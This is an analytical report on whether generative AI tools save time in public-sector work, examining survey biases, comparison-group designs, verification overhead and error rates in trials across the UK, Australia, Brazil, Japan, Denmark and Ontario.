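22% of respondents said Copilot had given them false or misleading information as fact, 43% said it had not and 11% were unsure. Most of the rest did not answer. The 22% is the share of respondents who noticed a mistake at some point in the pilot, not the share of outputs that contained one. Someone who never checked the outputs would also answer no. Nobody audited a sample of outputs to measure the error rate.

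The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, although it collected little data on the question. Some interviewees spent the saved time on more strategic work, and others went to training sessions or took a lunchtime walk. A few colleagues without licences said they had not noticed any improvement.

### What a comparison group adds

The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, came closer to a proper test. It surveyed 1,716 of the 3,549 central office staff who had Copilot licences and, a few weeks later, 2,535 similar staff who did not. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) puts the saving at 19 minutes a day. The estimate comes from a regression, a statistical method that compares users with non-users while holding other measured differences constant. In its usual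 form,

$$Y_i = \alpha + \beta T_i + \gamma X_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $Y_i$ is the time that person $i$ spends on routine tasks, $T_i$ is 1 for Copilot users and 0 for everyone else, and $X_i$ stands for characteristics such as grade, age and job. The term $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything the survey did not measure. The coefficient $\beta$ is the difference that remains between users and non-users once the model has allowed for $X_i$, and the department presents it as minutes saved.

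The difference was 10 minutes with no controls, and 10 to 12 minutes after the analysts controlled for each person's part of the department, grade, gender, age, job and health. It rose to 19 minutes when they also controlled for interest in AI.

The department's explanation is that people who are keen on AI tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway. Suppose keen staff spend 59 minutes a day on emails without Copilot and 40 minutes with it, while the less keen comparison group spends 50. The raw difference between the groups is 10 minutes, but the keen staff have saved 19. The explanation is reasonable, and without the adjustment the estimate might well be too low.

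The licences were not allocated at random. Staff got them on a first-come, first-served basis, often after a manager or colleague nominated them, and users differed from non-users far more in their interest in AI than in age or grade. The department also took no measurements before the trial. It asked people in February how interested they had been before they got Copilot, so months of using the tool may have affected their memory. If interest in AI alone can move the estimate by eight minutes, something the survey missed, such as workload, might move it too. The 95% confidence interval of 17 to 22 minutes accounts only for sampling error.

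The department used seemingly unrelated regression to estimate its equations for time, job satisfaction and work quality jointly. When every equation has the same controls, as these appear to, this method gives the same coefficients as separate regressions, so it does not correct for differences between staff who chose to use Copilot and those who did not.

Respondents also chose time bands, and the analysts used the bottom of each band, so "15 to 30 minutes" became 15. Doing this for both users and non-users does not make the difference between them cautious. If a non-user chose 30 to 60 minutes and a user chose 15 to 30, the recorded difference is 15 minutes, but the real one could be anything from zero to 45.

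The 19 minutes may not be a daily total. The department estimated savings of 26 minutes for searching, 25 for email, 24 for summarising, 20 for writing and editing, 19 for scheduling, 17 for checking one's own writing, 15 for data analysis or coding, and 9 for meeting notes. These average 19, so the headline figure appears to be the saving per task. Together they add up to 155 minutes a day. But when asked directly in the same survey, 30% of users said they saved more than an hour a day, 33% between 30 and 60 minutes, and 27% less than 30 minutes. Those answers average about 37 minutes a day, using the midpoints from the cross-government trial.

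The measure of quality is weaker still, because only the users assessed their work. They rated their satisfaction with it about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. In interviews, most users said they reviewed Copilot's output out of professional habit. For a few, the checking cancelled out the time saved, and one felt it would have been better to do the work by hand from the start.

### Australia

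Australia's trial started earlier and reached a similar conclusion. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Executive summary*, government agencies gave out more than 5,765 Copilot licences between January and June 2024 and chose the recipients themselves. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* report 831 replies to the final survey. Of the respondents, 69% said Copilot made them faster and 61% said it improved the quality of their work.

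Staff estimated that Copilot saved them 1.1 hours a day on summarising, 1.0 on first drafts and 0.8 on searching for information. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Key insights* describes these figures as a likely upper bound, because they are calculated as if everyone did each task every day. Only about a third of participants used Copilot daily.

The Australian evaluators paid more attention to checking than most. They found that staff almost always had to edit Copilot's drafts to suit the audience, and that the tool could not reproduce the usual style of government documents. Many participants checked its output closely because they feared invented facts. Some read the entire document, which used up much of the time they had saved. Further prompts could improve a draft, but users did not think them worth the effort. For slides, 7% said that Copilot made the task take longer, as did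 6% for data analysis and code.

The Australian trial shows that verification overhead was common, but the evaluators did not quantify it. The trial also raises doubt about who would catch a mistake that the user missed. In a mid-trial survey, 61% of managers could not confidently tell which work Copilot had helped to produce, so a manager who wanted to check such work more closely would have to rely on staff to declare it.

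The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) reviews the department's own 14-week trial with 218 staff. It calculates that a mid-level official would need to move only about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work to cover the cost of the licence. This calculation leaves out training time and assumes that all the time moved is well spent, and the Treasury did not measure time saved on basic tasks. It found no clear evidence that Copilot improved the results of staff's work, though it thought the trial might have been too short to tell. Most participants used the tool two or three times a week or less, and some gave up because they had expected too much of it.

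### Case records in Brasília

Two Brazilian cases use official records instead of opinions. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes a training method that Gomes introduced in two units of the Federal District government, which covers the capital, Brasília. Staff took a 20-hour course and then worked with free versions of commercial chatbots. They loaded the relevant laws into the chatbot, asked about a case without identifying anyone in it, and added the real details outside the tool.

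In one unit, which handles disciplinary cases in the health department, average processing time fell 18.2%, from 17.9 days in 2023 to 14.7 days in 2024. In the other, which checks spending and contracts in the economic development department, it fell from 34 days in 2024 to 17 in 2025, while cases rose from 256 to 336 and technical reports from 66 to 122. Gomes reports that the teams stayed the same, so the second unit produced more with the same people.

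These figures include checking time, which is unusual. In the economic development unit, the drafter, the supervisor and the official who signed each document all had to review it, and the measured time ran until the document left the unit. But this was elapsed time, so it included days when a case sat in a queue. In the health unit, the time for one type of case fell from 18 days to less than one. Faster drafting alone can hardly explain that, and a change in how the office ran its queue probably explains much of it.

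The health unit's caseload also fell after the change, from 1,752 to 1,581. Its output of the main documents fell in proportion, so a lighter load may explain at least some of the shorter wait. The timing also complicates the comparison, because the government's training school approved the official course in July 2024, halfway through the year that Gomes counts as the first under the method.

Gomes discloses that he designed the method, taught the course, managed both units and signed the report that supplies the health unit's figures. He took charge of each unit when it adopted the method, and staff reorganised their paperwork at the same time. He argues that similar gains in two different offices are less likely to be a coincidence, but this argument is weaker because he managed both, and a capable new manager could also improve two offices in a row. The records show that the economic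 development unit became more productive, but they cannot show how much of the gain came from AI.

### Newer tools

Nearly all this evidence describes tools from 2024 or early 2025, and evaluations are slow to appear. For example, the Department for Business and Trade's Redbox trial ended in March 2025, but the UK government did not publish the evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), until September 2026.

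The best recent comparison comes from Japan, where the government is testing its own AI system, Gennai, on a large scale. Respondents to the first user survey saved an estimated 1.83 hours a week, or about 22 minutes a working day, according to *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026), a summary of the Digital Agency's results by the news site AiSeek. About 31% of respondents said they rarely or never used the system.

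AiSeek's longer Japanese article (2026) adds that 6,439 of the 180,000 officials in the trial replied to the survey. Some complained that the output was not accurate enough. Others said that a task now took them longer, but that they could aim for a higher standard. Staff also worried that work would shift from colleagues without access to those who had it. The survey had no comparison group, so the similarity between its result and the British 26 minutes may reflect how people answer such questions more than the effect of the tools.

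Better models have probably made some of the British results out of date. The poor scores in Excel and PowerPoint are the most likely to have changed, because current models handle data far better than those of late 2024. Staff probably also throw away fewer drafts now. But in the Business and Trade diaries, unused output accounted for only about 230 of the roughly 790 hours that the adjustments removed. The rest came from tasks that people did only because they had the tool, and people may well do more of them with a more capable assistant.

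It is harder to guess how much checking time newer tools save, especially agents. Microsoft added agents to Copilot during the UK trial, too late for the Government Digital Service to evaluate them. Participants who tried them found that, when an agent drew on a folder of files, it often could not identify which documents its answer came from. A caseworker then has to search the folder to check a single sentence. In Japan, officials have been able to use agents in Gennai since 20 October 2026, probably too late for the first survey to include them.

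## Do reported time savings match measured output?

To report how much time a tool saved, a person has to compare how long a task took with how long it would have taken without the tool. An official who drafts a briefing with Copilot in 40 minutes has to guess the second number, because she did not also write the briefing without Copilot. Most of the government trials rely on such guesses, and the best test of how accurately people make them comes from software development.

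Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on software they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to cut the time by 24% and believed after the trial that it had cut it by 20%.

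The measured times came from the programmers' own notes of how long each job took. They could evidently record those times and still misjudge how long the jobs would have taken otherwise, even after weeks of doing similar jobs both ways. For an office, this suggests asking staff how long jobs took with the tool and without it, then calculating the difference for them.

### Why the guesses run high

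Part of the reason people overestimate time savings is probably that checking a fluent draft is less tiring than writing one, and people may judge time partly by effort. They may also remember a report that took ten minutes instead of an hour more readily than three prompts that led nowhere. Trials that rely on volunteers attract many keen users, who have a further reason to remember the tool favourably.

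People also count work they would not otherwise have done, as in the Business and Trade diaries. Suppose an official used to spend two hours on a briefing. With AI it takes her one hour, and she spends the other making charts that would have taken five hours by hand but are worth only half an hour of her usual work. She did seven hours' work in two, which makes her 3.5 times as fast, but the value of what she produced in that time rose by 25%, from two hours' worth of her usual work to two and a half.

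A survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026) suggests a large gap between reported gains in speed and in value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. Even the value estimates may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions, and METR concluded that the two whose public results it could inspect had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR approached by email replied, so the sample may well lean towards enthusiasts.

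### What each design corrects

Researchers have several ways to replace the imagined number with an observed one, and each deals with a different bias.

| Design | Bias it corrects | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Timing each task | Faulty memory of how long the work took | Nobody knows the time without the tool |
| Comparison group | Changes that affect everyone, such as a quiet year | Users may differ from non-users |
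| Random allocation | Keen or quick staff choosing the tool | People refuse, drop out or ignore the rules |
| Fixing the tasks before allocation | Extra tasks that exist only because of the tool | Useful new work goes uncounted |
| Counting output | Saved minutes that produce nothing | Staff produce smaller or worse units |
| Blind audit of quality | Speed gained by checking less | Auditors miss errors too |

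Suppose five of the permit office's ten caseworkers volunteer to use the drafting tool. The year before, the volunteers averaged 1,700 decisions each and their colleagues 1,500. The year after, they average 1,900 and 1,600. The volunteers now make 300 more decisions than their colleagues and 200 more than they did the year before, but they were already quicker and their colleagues also improved. Subtracting the colleagues' improvement of 100 from the volunteers' 200 leaves 100 decisions each that the tool might explain. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The estimate is wrong if the volunteers were already improving faster than the others. Allocating the tool at random would make that unlikely in a large enough group.

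Random allocation has become harder, as METR (2026) found when it repeated its experiment from August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. With AI, jobs took 18% less time for the ten who had taken part before and 4% less for the newcomers, although both margins of error included no change. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because some programmers refused to join and 30% to 50% held back jobs to avoid working without AI. One finished none of the jobs on which AI was forbidden. The keenest staff were probably over-represented in the Copilot trials, but here their absence lowered the estimate. A department that wants a fair comparison should therefore time the work before staff come to depend on the tool.

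Even in a good trial, the measured effect depends on how the results are averaged. If AI turns a 10-minute email into a 20-minute one and a 100-minute report into an 80-minute one, the average change per task is a 40% slowdown, but the total time, which is what a budget holder needs, falls from 110 minutes to 100. Lijo re-analysed the 246 jobs from the first METR trial and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the method of averaging, and 34% without an adjustment for a chance imbalance between the two sets of jobs. Because the programmers did each job only once, the share of jobs on which AI helped can be narrowed only to between 3% and 82%.

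### Public employees in ten countries

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, November 2026) relies on opinions alone, collected in a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public employees in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries. Among those who had used AI, 79% said it had improved their productivity, but only 29% said it had increased what their employer expected of them.

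The gains may be small or imaginary, since managers would presumably ask for more from staff who had become much more productive. The productivity question had no threshold, so someone who saved five minutes a week could truthfully agree. Managers may also not know about the gains. In the EU countries, 65% of respondents used generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images), while 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. A teacher who finishes her paperwork early with a private ChatGPT account has no reason to tell her manager.

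The 29% combines two very different results. More than half of South African users reported higher expectations, against fewer than 20% in the UK, the EU and the US. South Africans made up nearly a third of the users in the sample, so they account for about half of those who reported higher expectations. The researchers did not weight the answers, and a sample with fewer South Africans would have produced a wider gap.

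South Africa also had the highest rate of formal adoption, at just over half, which fits the idea that managers ask for more once they know about the tools. This is weak evidence, because the South African respondents were younger and more of them worked in technology, where expectations had risen most overall. The researchers recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, so the sample probably leans towards people who are comfortable with technology.

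Esnaashari and colleagues worry that employers may use the saved time to demand more of workers instead of returning it to them. Higher demands are one of the main ways saved time becomes more service for taxpayers, but they may also cause stress, and a service that loses experienced staff may end up less productive. The survey did not measure output or checking time, so it cannot show which of these happened. Most users felt helped and, outside South Africa, few had been asked to do more by early 2025.

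### Danish pay and hours

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, including office clerks, teachers and legal professionals. They used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared.

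Two years after launch, chatbots had an average effect of about zero on earnings and hours, and the estimates rule out effects above 2%. The result held for daily users and for people who reported large gains. Staffing and wage bills changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not.

Pay and hours do not measure output, however. About 85% of users said they moved the time they saved to other tasks, which would leave their hours unchanged even if they got more done. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saving at 3%, just over an hour in a 37-hour week. The effect on pay or hours would have exceeded the 2% limit only if employers had passed on more than about two-thirds of that saving. The Danish data are therefore good evidence that time savings had not led to higher pay or shorter hours, but they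 provide little evidence about whether offices produced more.

Some of the time saved may have gone into new tasks. In the survey, about 17% of chatbot users whose employers promoted the tools had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 8% of those whose employers did nothing to promote them. The new tasks included reviewing AI output for quality and writing rules for its use. An economist may count these as new work that AI creates for people, but in a department's accounts much of this work would be verification overhead or integration cost.

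### More code, less reading

Software companies record every step of production, so researchers can follow a time saving further than in most offices. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of accepted pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in.

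By April 2026, developers at one company were each proposing 2.09 times as many changes a month as in early 2025. The researchers attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to each person's own use of AI, because that much remains when they compare developers with colleagues in the same month. The rest of the rise affected all developers at once, and the researchers cannot tell from the data how much of it came from AI. Developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. Output rose only about 12% when a person started using AI, and the gain grew with use. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing.

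Reviewers could not keep up, because the company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. As a result, roughly four times as many changes went through without a human comment. AI reviewers made up for the shortfall and covered about 84% of changes by the end. The typical human reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but doubled the number they approved without comment.

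The proportion of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which suggests that sudden failures did not become more common. It is weaker evidence about problems that emerge slowly, because badly designed code can work for years before someone has to alter it. The company's chosen measure captured the increase in speed but not the reduction in checking.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main code-sharing website, through to finished products. Because many programmers now use AI privately, apparent non-users make a poor comparison group, so the researchers matched each user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Adopting every generation of AI tool raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180%, projects worked on by 50% and releases (published versions) by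 30%. Four large app stores also gained new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise.

The researchers explain the shrinking gain by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both inputs have equal weight, the standard formula for output is

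$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $A$ is the AI's output, $H$ is human effort and the exponent follows from the elasticity. Suppose the permit office fitted this pattern, with $A$ as the number of drafts and $H$ as the work of the people who check and sign them. Doubling the drafts with the same signatories would raise the number of decisions by 21%. An unlimited supply of drafts would raise it by 26% and no further. The equal weights are an assumption, but with any weights an elasticity this low puts a ceiling on the gain.

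### From programmers to caseworkers

The bias in people's estimates of time saved probably carries over most directly from programming to government work, because an official writing a briefing also has to imagine doing the work without the tool. There was a hint of this bias in the Business and Trade pilot, where Excel users lost time under observation while diary keepers reported large savings.

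These effects are unlikely to be the same size in public administration. The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, and METR itself believes that programmers are now faster with AI. The doubling comes from a company with unlimited AI budgets, where spending on one tool rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer in nine months. It also comes from work in which automatic tests catch many faults and a bad change is easy to undo. A wrong refusal of a disabled parking permit is harder to undo, because somebody has to appeal first. He et al. also cite a public-sector study of programmers that found no significant change. In their own company, the gain was 44% in newer code but only 12% in code from before 2022, which is too small to distinguish from chance. If old office systems behave like old code, gains would be smaller in the British government, which has many such systems.

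The permit office faces the same bottleneck, with one difference. An app developer can release a product that nobody wants, but the permit office decides only the applications it receives. Once it has cleared the backlog, any further gain has to come from lower costs or better decisions.

Offices could copy the method more easily than the results, because a case system usually records when a caseworker opens a file, when a supervisor signs the decision and whether an appeal overturns it. Managers could introduce a tool team by team, in random order, and compare how many decisions survive appeal with and without it. If that number became a target without other checks, caseworkers could meet it by taking the easy files first.

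### Are reported savings still useful?

In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published a briefing that criticised the evidence for AI productivity in the British public sector. *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026), by an associate director at the institute, lists six weaknesses. Studies measure time and cost but seldom the quality or fairness of a service, and they leave out the lifetime cost of the technology. Researchers reuse one another's weak methods. Positive figures get the headlines, AI companies shape much of the research, and few evaluators follow up after a pilot ends. According to Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, the briefing also warns that single studies can influence decisions worth billions, and that new tools now automate the existing methods of estimating savings.

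Parker singles out surveys that give people no way to report that a task took longer. If a tool saves half the staff 20 minutes a day and delays the other half by 20 minutes, the true average saving is zero, but a survey that records every loss as zero will show an average saving of 10 minutes. The cross-government Copilot survey had this fault, since its lowest option was "none or less than 5 minutes".

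Most of the criticism is fair, although the institute's preferred measures, such as service quality and equal access, take longer to collect, and changes in them are harder to attribute to one tool. He and colleagues found little gain at the start and a large one after ten months. A three-month trial that counted only output would have missed most of that gain. Surveys are cheap and quick, and METR still recommends them as one source among several, but suggests that they ask about value instead of speed and include managers as well as users.

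If people tend to overstate their savings, a report of no saving is more reliable than a report of a large one. Scheduling, on which even enthusiasts in the Copilot diaries reported no saving, would therefore be a poor candidate for a wider rollout. A reported saving of an hour a day is a reason to time that task properly, but it is not yet a sound basis for a budget. Danish workers who reported substantial gains had the same trends in pay and hours as comparable people who did not use chatbots.

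## How much checking do AI records, summaries and answers to the public need?

How long a check takes depends heavily on what the checker can compare the output with. A probation officer reading an AI summary of her own meeting can compare it with her memory. An analyst checking how AI sorted replies to a public consultation can read each reply on the screen. A taxpayer who asks a chatbot about a deduction has nothing to compare the answer with.

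### Where 200,000 hours came from

Justice Transcribe records probation officers' meetings with the people they supervise and writes a summary of each one. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) reports that staff used it to summarise over 1.2 million meetings between October 2025 and the end of July 2026. The ministry assumes that the tool saves about 10 minutes a meeting, which comes to about 200,000 hours in total.

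The ministry calls this "an illustrative estimate only" and warns that it ignores differences in the length and type of meeting, in how staff use the tool and in the quality of the summaries. It does not say whether the 10-minute saving is before or after subtracting the time spent checking.

The Ministry of Justice also gave the 10-minute figure in its February release, when staff had summarised 150,000 meetings, and in its June release, when they had summarised 800,000. Because the saving per meeting never changed, the total time saved shows only how often staff used the tool. The total has sometimes appeared without the caveats. According to Solicitor News' *Justice transcribes data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised*, the ministry told Parliament that the first 800,000 meetings represented around 130,000 hours saved, and it has since said that the tool "has saved more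 than 160,000 hours".

In October 2026 the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor, published *Productivity improvement*, a case study of the tool written as a practical guide for other managers. Its five steps run from finding an opportunity to making the change routine. Scottish Legal News' *England: AI transcription tool saves probation officers time* (2026) gives the case study's main figure as a possible saving of 450,000 hours a year, and adds that staff reported writing notes faster, keeping better records and engaging better with the people they supervise.

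The Ministry of Justice had published the same figure of 450,000 hours in June as a modelled forecast, "not a measure of observed time saved". Saving that much at 10 minutes per meeting would take 2.7 million meetings a year, which is close to the pace of June and July. The forecast therefore looks like current use multiplied by the same 10-minute assumption. Spread over the 12,000 probation officers in the ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, the saving comes to about one working week each per year.

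By June, users had left more than 63,000 ratings of the tool, with an average of 4.7 stars out of 5, although the ministry notes that these were voluntary and may not represent all users. The ratings measure officers' satisfaction with the summaries rather than accuracy, and the releases contain no error rate.

### Two minutes, or line by line

The Ada Lovelace Institute studied similar tools in social work and asked how people check them. Its researchers interviewed 39 people across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for social care law. Most interviewees were social workers who used the tools.

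Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, described the results at a webinar transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*. Some social workers had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Some checked every line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted the note into the council's system. Parker (2026) says in *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article about the same study, that some spent hours checking.

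Social workers took full responsibility for the notes, but nobody had settled what a proper check should involve. The errors they caught ranged from misspelt names to a passage about suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. Some errors were of emphasis. For example, a summary might dwell on the weather or a family's pets when the important fact was that the parents' arguments were distressing the child. Every statement in such a summary can be true, so a checker who looks only for false statements will pass it.

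No interviewee thought that errors were getting past their own checks, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records, which suggests that some staff miss errors without realising it. An office that estimates its undetected errors by asking staff how carefully they check will probably get too low a figure.

Checking times varied widely in the interviews, which don't provide an average and covered only a small, mostly enthusiastic group. The findings probably still apply to probation officers, who also write up sensitive conversations under heavy caseloads. In *Scribe and Prejudice*, the Probation Institute saw "many resonances with probation" in the study.

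Councils can add further checks that users' own estimates leave out. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, told the same webinar that members of a pilot team had each saved up to nine hours a week. His staff must edit every note, and their managers then check that records are personal to the family and do not read as though AI wrote them. The council trained 1,100 people, but only about 300 use the tool regularly, so most of the training has so far saved no time. Once the tool has been in full use for a year, Morgan plans to repeat an earlier study of how staff spend their time, which should be better evidence than the pilot.

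Measuring only writing time leaves out some gains. Morgan's staff used to pause supervision meetings to write down what they had agreed, and some told him that this took 30% to 40% of complex meetings. Ten minutes could therefore be too low for some meetings. Handwritten notes also leave things out, and Parker suggests that AI notes may be as good as an overstretched social worker's, or better.

Checking is valuable to the public for more than the errors it catches. Jed Meers, a legal researcher at the University of York, ran an experiment in which carers in England read about a care assessment. He randomly varied whether the social worker took notes by hand, used AI and checked the summary, or used AI with no mention of a check. Carers rated the version that mentioned no check much worse on almost every measure. When the social worker checked the summary, carers rated the AI version higher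 than handwritten notes for transparency and lower for privacy.

### How much checking cancels 10 minutes?

If the ministry's 10 minutes are a gross saving, the net saving is what remains after subtracting the time lost to checking, repairs and undetected errors. Over 1.2 million meetings, each minute of checking per meeting takes 20,000 hours. A 10-minute check would cancel the whole saving even if every summary were right.

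Some summaries will be wrong. Suppose one in five needs five minutes of repair, and one in 200 contains an error that the officer misses and that later takes four hours of staff time to fix. These rates are invented. Repairs then take an average of 1 minute a meeting and missed errors 1.2 minutes, so the saving disappears once checking takes 7.8 minutes.

| Checking time per meeting | Net saving if every summary is right | Net saving with these errors |
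|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 hours | 156,000 hours |
| 2 min | 160,000 hours | 116,000 hours |
| 5 min | 100,000 hours | 56,000 hours |
| 7.8 min | 44,000 hours | 0 |
| 10 min | 0 | −44,000 hours |
| 20 min | −200,000 hours | −244,000 hours |

The top rows of the last column are too generous, because a shorter check would let more errors through.

Checking a summary against the full transcript would take longer than 10 minutes. At 150 words a minute, a half-hour conversation produces a transcript of 4,500 words, which takes about 19 minutes to read. Officers can save time only by checking the summary from memory, which works better straight after the meeting than at the end of a day of five meetings.

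The Ministry of Justice reported that AI tools cut note-taking time by 75% in an earlier pilot in probation services in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales. If the 10 minutes saved per note reflect the same cut, an officer used to spend about 13 minutes on a note and now spends just over three, which would have to include checking.

Colleagues who later use the record to assess risk or write a court report have no memory of the meeting, so they rely on the officer's check. The foreword to McClory-Tiarks (2026), a paper for the probation inspectorate, warns that adopting AI for one task can affect linked tasks. It recommends that managers follow a set procedure before adopting a tool and withdraw the tool if harm emerges.

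Measuring the error rate would show how long checks need to take. The Ministry of Justice is planning a useful study of whether Justice Transcribe can meet the accuracy standards for Crown Court transcripts. The study would have to test summaries separately, because a summary of a perfect transcript can still omit something important.

### Twenty systems and two recordings

Ontario has published test results for AI summaries of medical consultations. Its procurement agency, Supply Ontario, draws up a list of approved AI note-taking systems for doctors and other clinicians. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how the agency chose them.

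Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The bidders ran them through their systems and sent back the notes, which medical professionals compared with the recordings. The notes from all 20 approved systems contained mistakes.

| Mistake | Systems that made it |
|---|---|
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one note | 17 of 20 |
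| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Invented information | 9 of 20 |
| Missed mental-health details in both notes | 6 of 20 |

Invented content included referrals for therapy that nobody had suggested and a statement that the doctor had found no masses. The table counts systems, not notes, so it does not show that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. For mental health, details were missing from 23 of 40 notes, since eleven systems left them out of one note and six left them out of both.

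The test used only two simulated recordings, and the results date from before April 2025, when the list came into use. Newer systems probably do better. But bidders produced the notes on their own premises and only had to sign a statement that they had not edited them. The auditors point out that a bidder could have processed a recording several times, so the results may overstate how well the systems perform.

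A doctor who reads the note will probably notice if it names the wrong drug, because she has just prescribed the right one. She is less likely to notice that a remark about the patient's mood is missing, because nothing on the page shows the omission. Under the guidelines, doctors were supposed to review the notes, but the systems did not require them to confirm that they had. A tick-box would take a few seconds and show little about how carefully anyone had read the note, but it would at least record who was responsible.

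Accuracy also carried little weight in the choice of supplier. It was worth 20 of 530 points, or about 4%, compared with 53 for willingness to accept the standard contract and 159 for a presence in Ontario. Bidders needed 371 points to pass, with no minimum for any single criterion, so one could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. A bidder with no presence in Ontario needed full marks on everything else. The approved systems averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

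Supply Ontario rejected the auditors' advice to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, saying that bidders also had to meet mandatory requirements. It agreed to set minimum scores in future and to explore with suppliers whether the systems could require doctors to confirm their review. An agency that buys a less accurate system saves some effort in testing, but every clinician who uses it has to check more.

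NHS England has moved some of that work to suppliers. In April 2025 it told hospitals and clinicians to use only systems registered as medical devices, and it requires suppliers to meet clinical standards for accuracy.

### Sorting replies to a consultation

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and officials normally read every reply and note its points. Consult, a tool built by the government's in-house AI team, proposes a list of themes and then matches each reply to them. Officials can correct both the themes and the matches.

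Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested it on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six officials divided up the replies, saw the themes that Consult had chosen for each one and changed any they disagreed with. The evaluators measured agreement with a standard score called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{2c + w + m}$$

Here $c$ is the number of themes that both the tool and the reviewer chose, $w$ the number that only the tool chose, and $m$ the number that only the reviewer chose. If Consult picks themes A and B and the reviewer adds C, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. The average score was 0.76, and the reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of replies.

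The median reply took 23 seconds to check, and 77% took less than a minute. Checking was quick because each reply was on the same screen as its themes and because some replies were short. Those checked in under five seconds averaged 12 words. The 23 seconds do not include approving the list of themes beforehand, which officials found mentally demanding and slow.

In an earlier test, two human reviewers had an F1 score of 0.81 with each other and chose identical themes for 62% of replies, so Consult seems to perform almost as well as a second person. But its score may be too high, because the Scottish reviewers saw its answer before giving their own. Many replies could reasonably go under more than one theme, and the score rises whenever a reviewer leaves a debatable choice alone.

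Most of the corrections fixed omissions. Reviewers added a theme 1,671 times and removed one 763 times. They used the label "Other", for points missing from the list of themes, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. Some of the reviewers' "Other" labels were mistakes or a way to mark hostile replies, and the officials later said that an earlier, longer list of themes had included most of the missing points.

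Individual mistakes matter less when officials only need to know which points came up most often. For most questions, a theme's rank moved by less than one place on average after review. But the mistakes did not cancel out as random ones would. On one question, more than half of the removals concerned a single theme. Consult had ranked it first, with 318 mentions, but after review it had 250 and another theme had 329. The same three themes stayed in the top three, as the evaluators say, but a minister asking for the most common point would have got a different answer before the review.

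In a larger consultation, on the water industry, Consult sorted more than 50,000 replies in about two hours for £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. That is 1.6 seconds of checking per reply. At the Scottish pace of 23 seconds, checking every reply would take around 320 hours, and 22 hours would cover about 3,400 replies, or 7%, so the experts presumably checked a sample. They also read the replies from important organisations in full, which is a form of risk tiering.

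In this test Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of experts, who scored 0.74 against each other. The government also reports that Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. The comparison is uneven, because Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other. But if agreement means choosing identical themes, a third group of experts that matched each of the others 55% of the time would match at least one of them at most 77.5% of the time. Consult's rate was higher, so it was probably at least as consistent as another team of experts.

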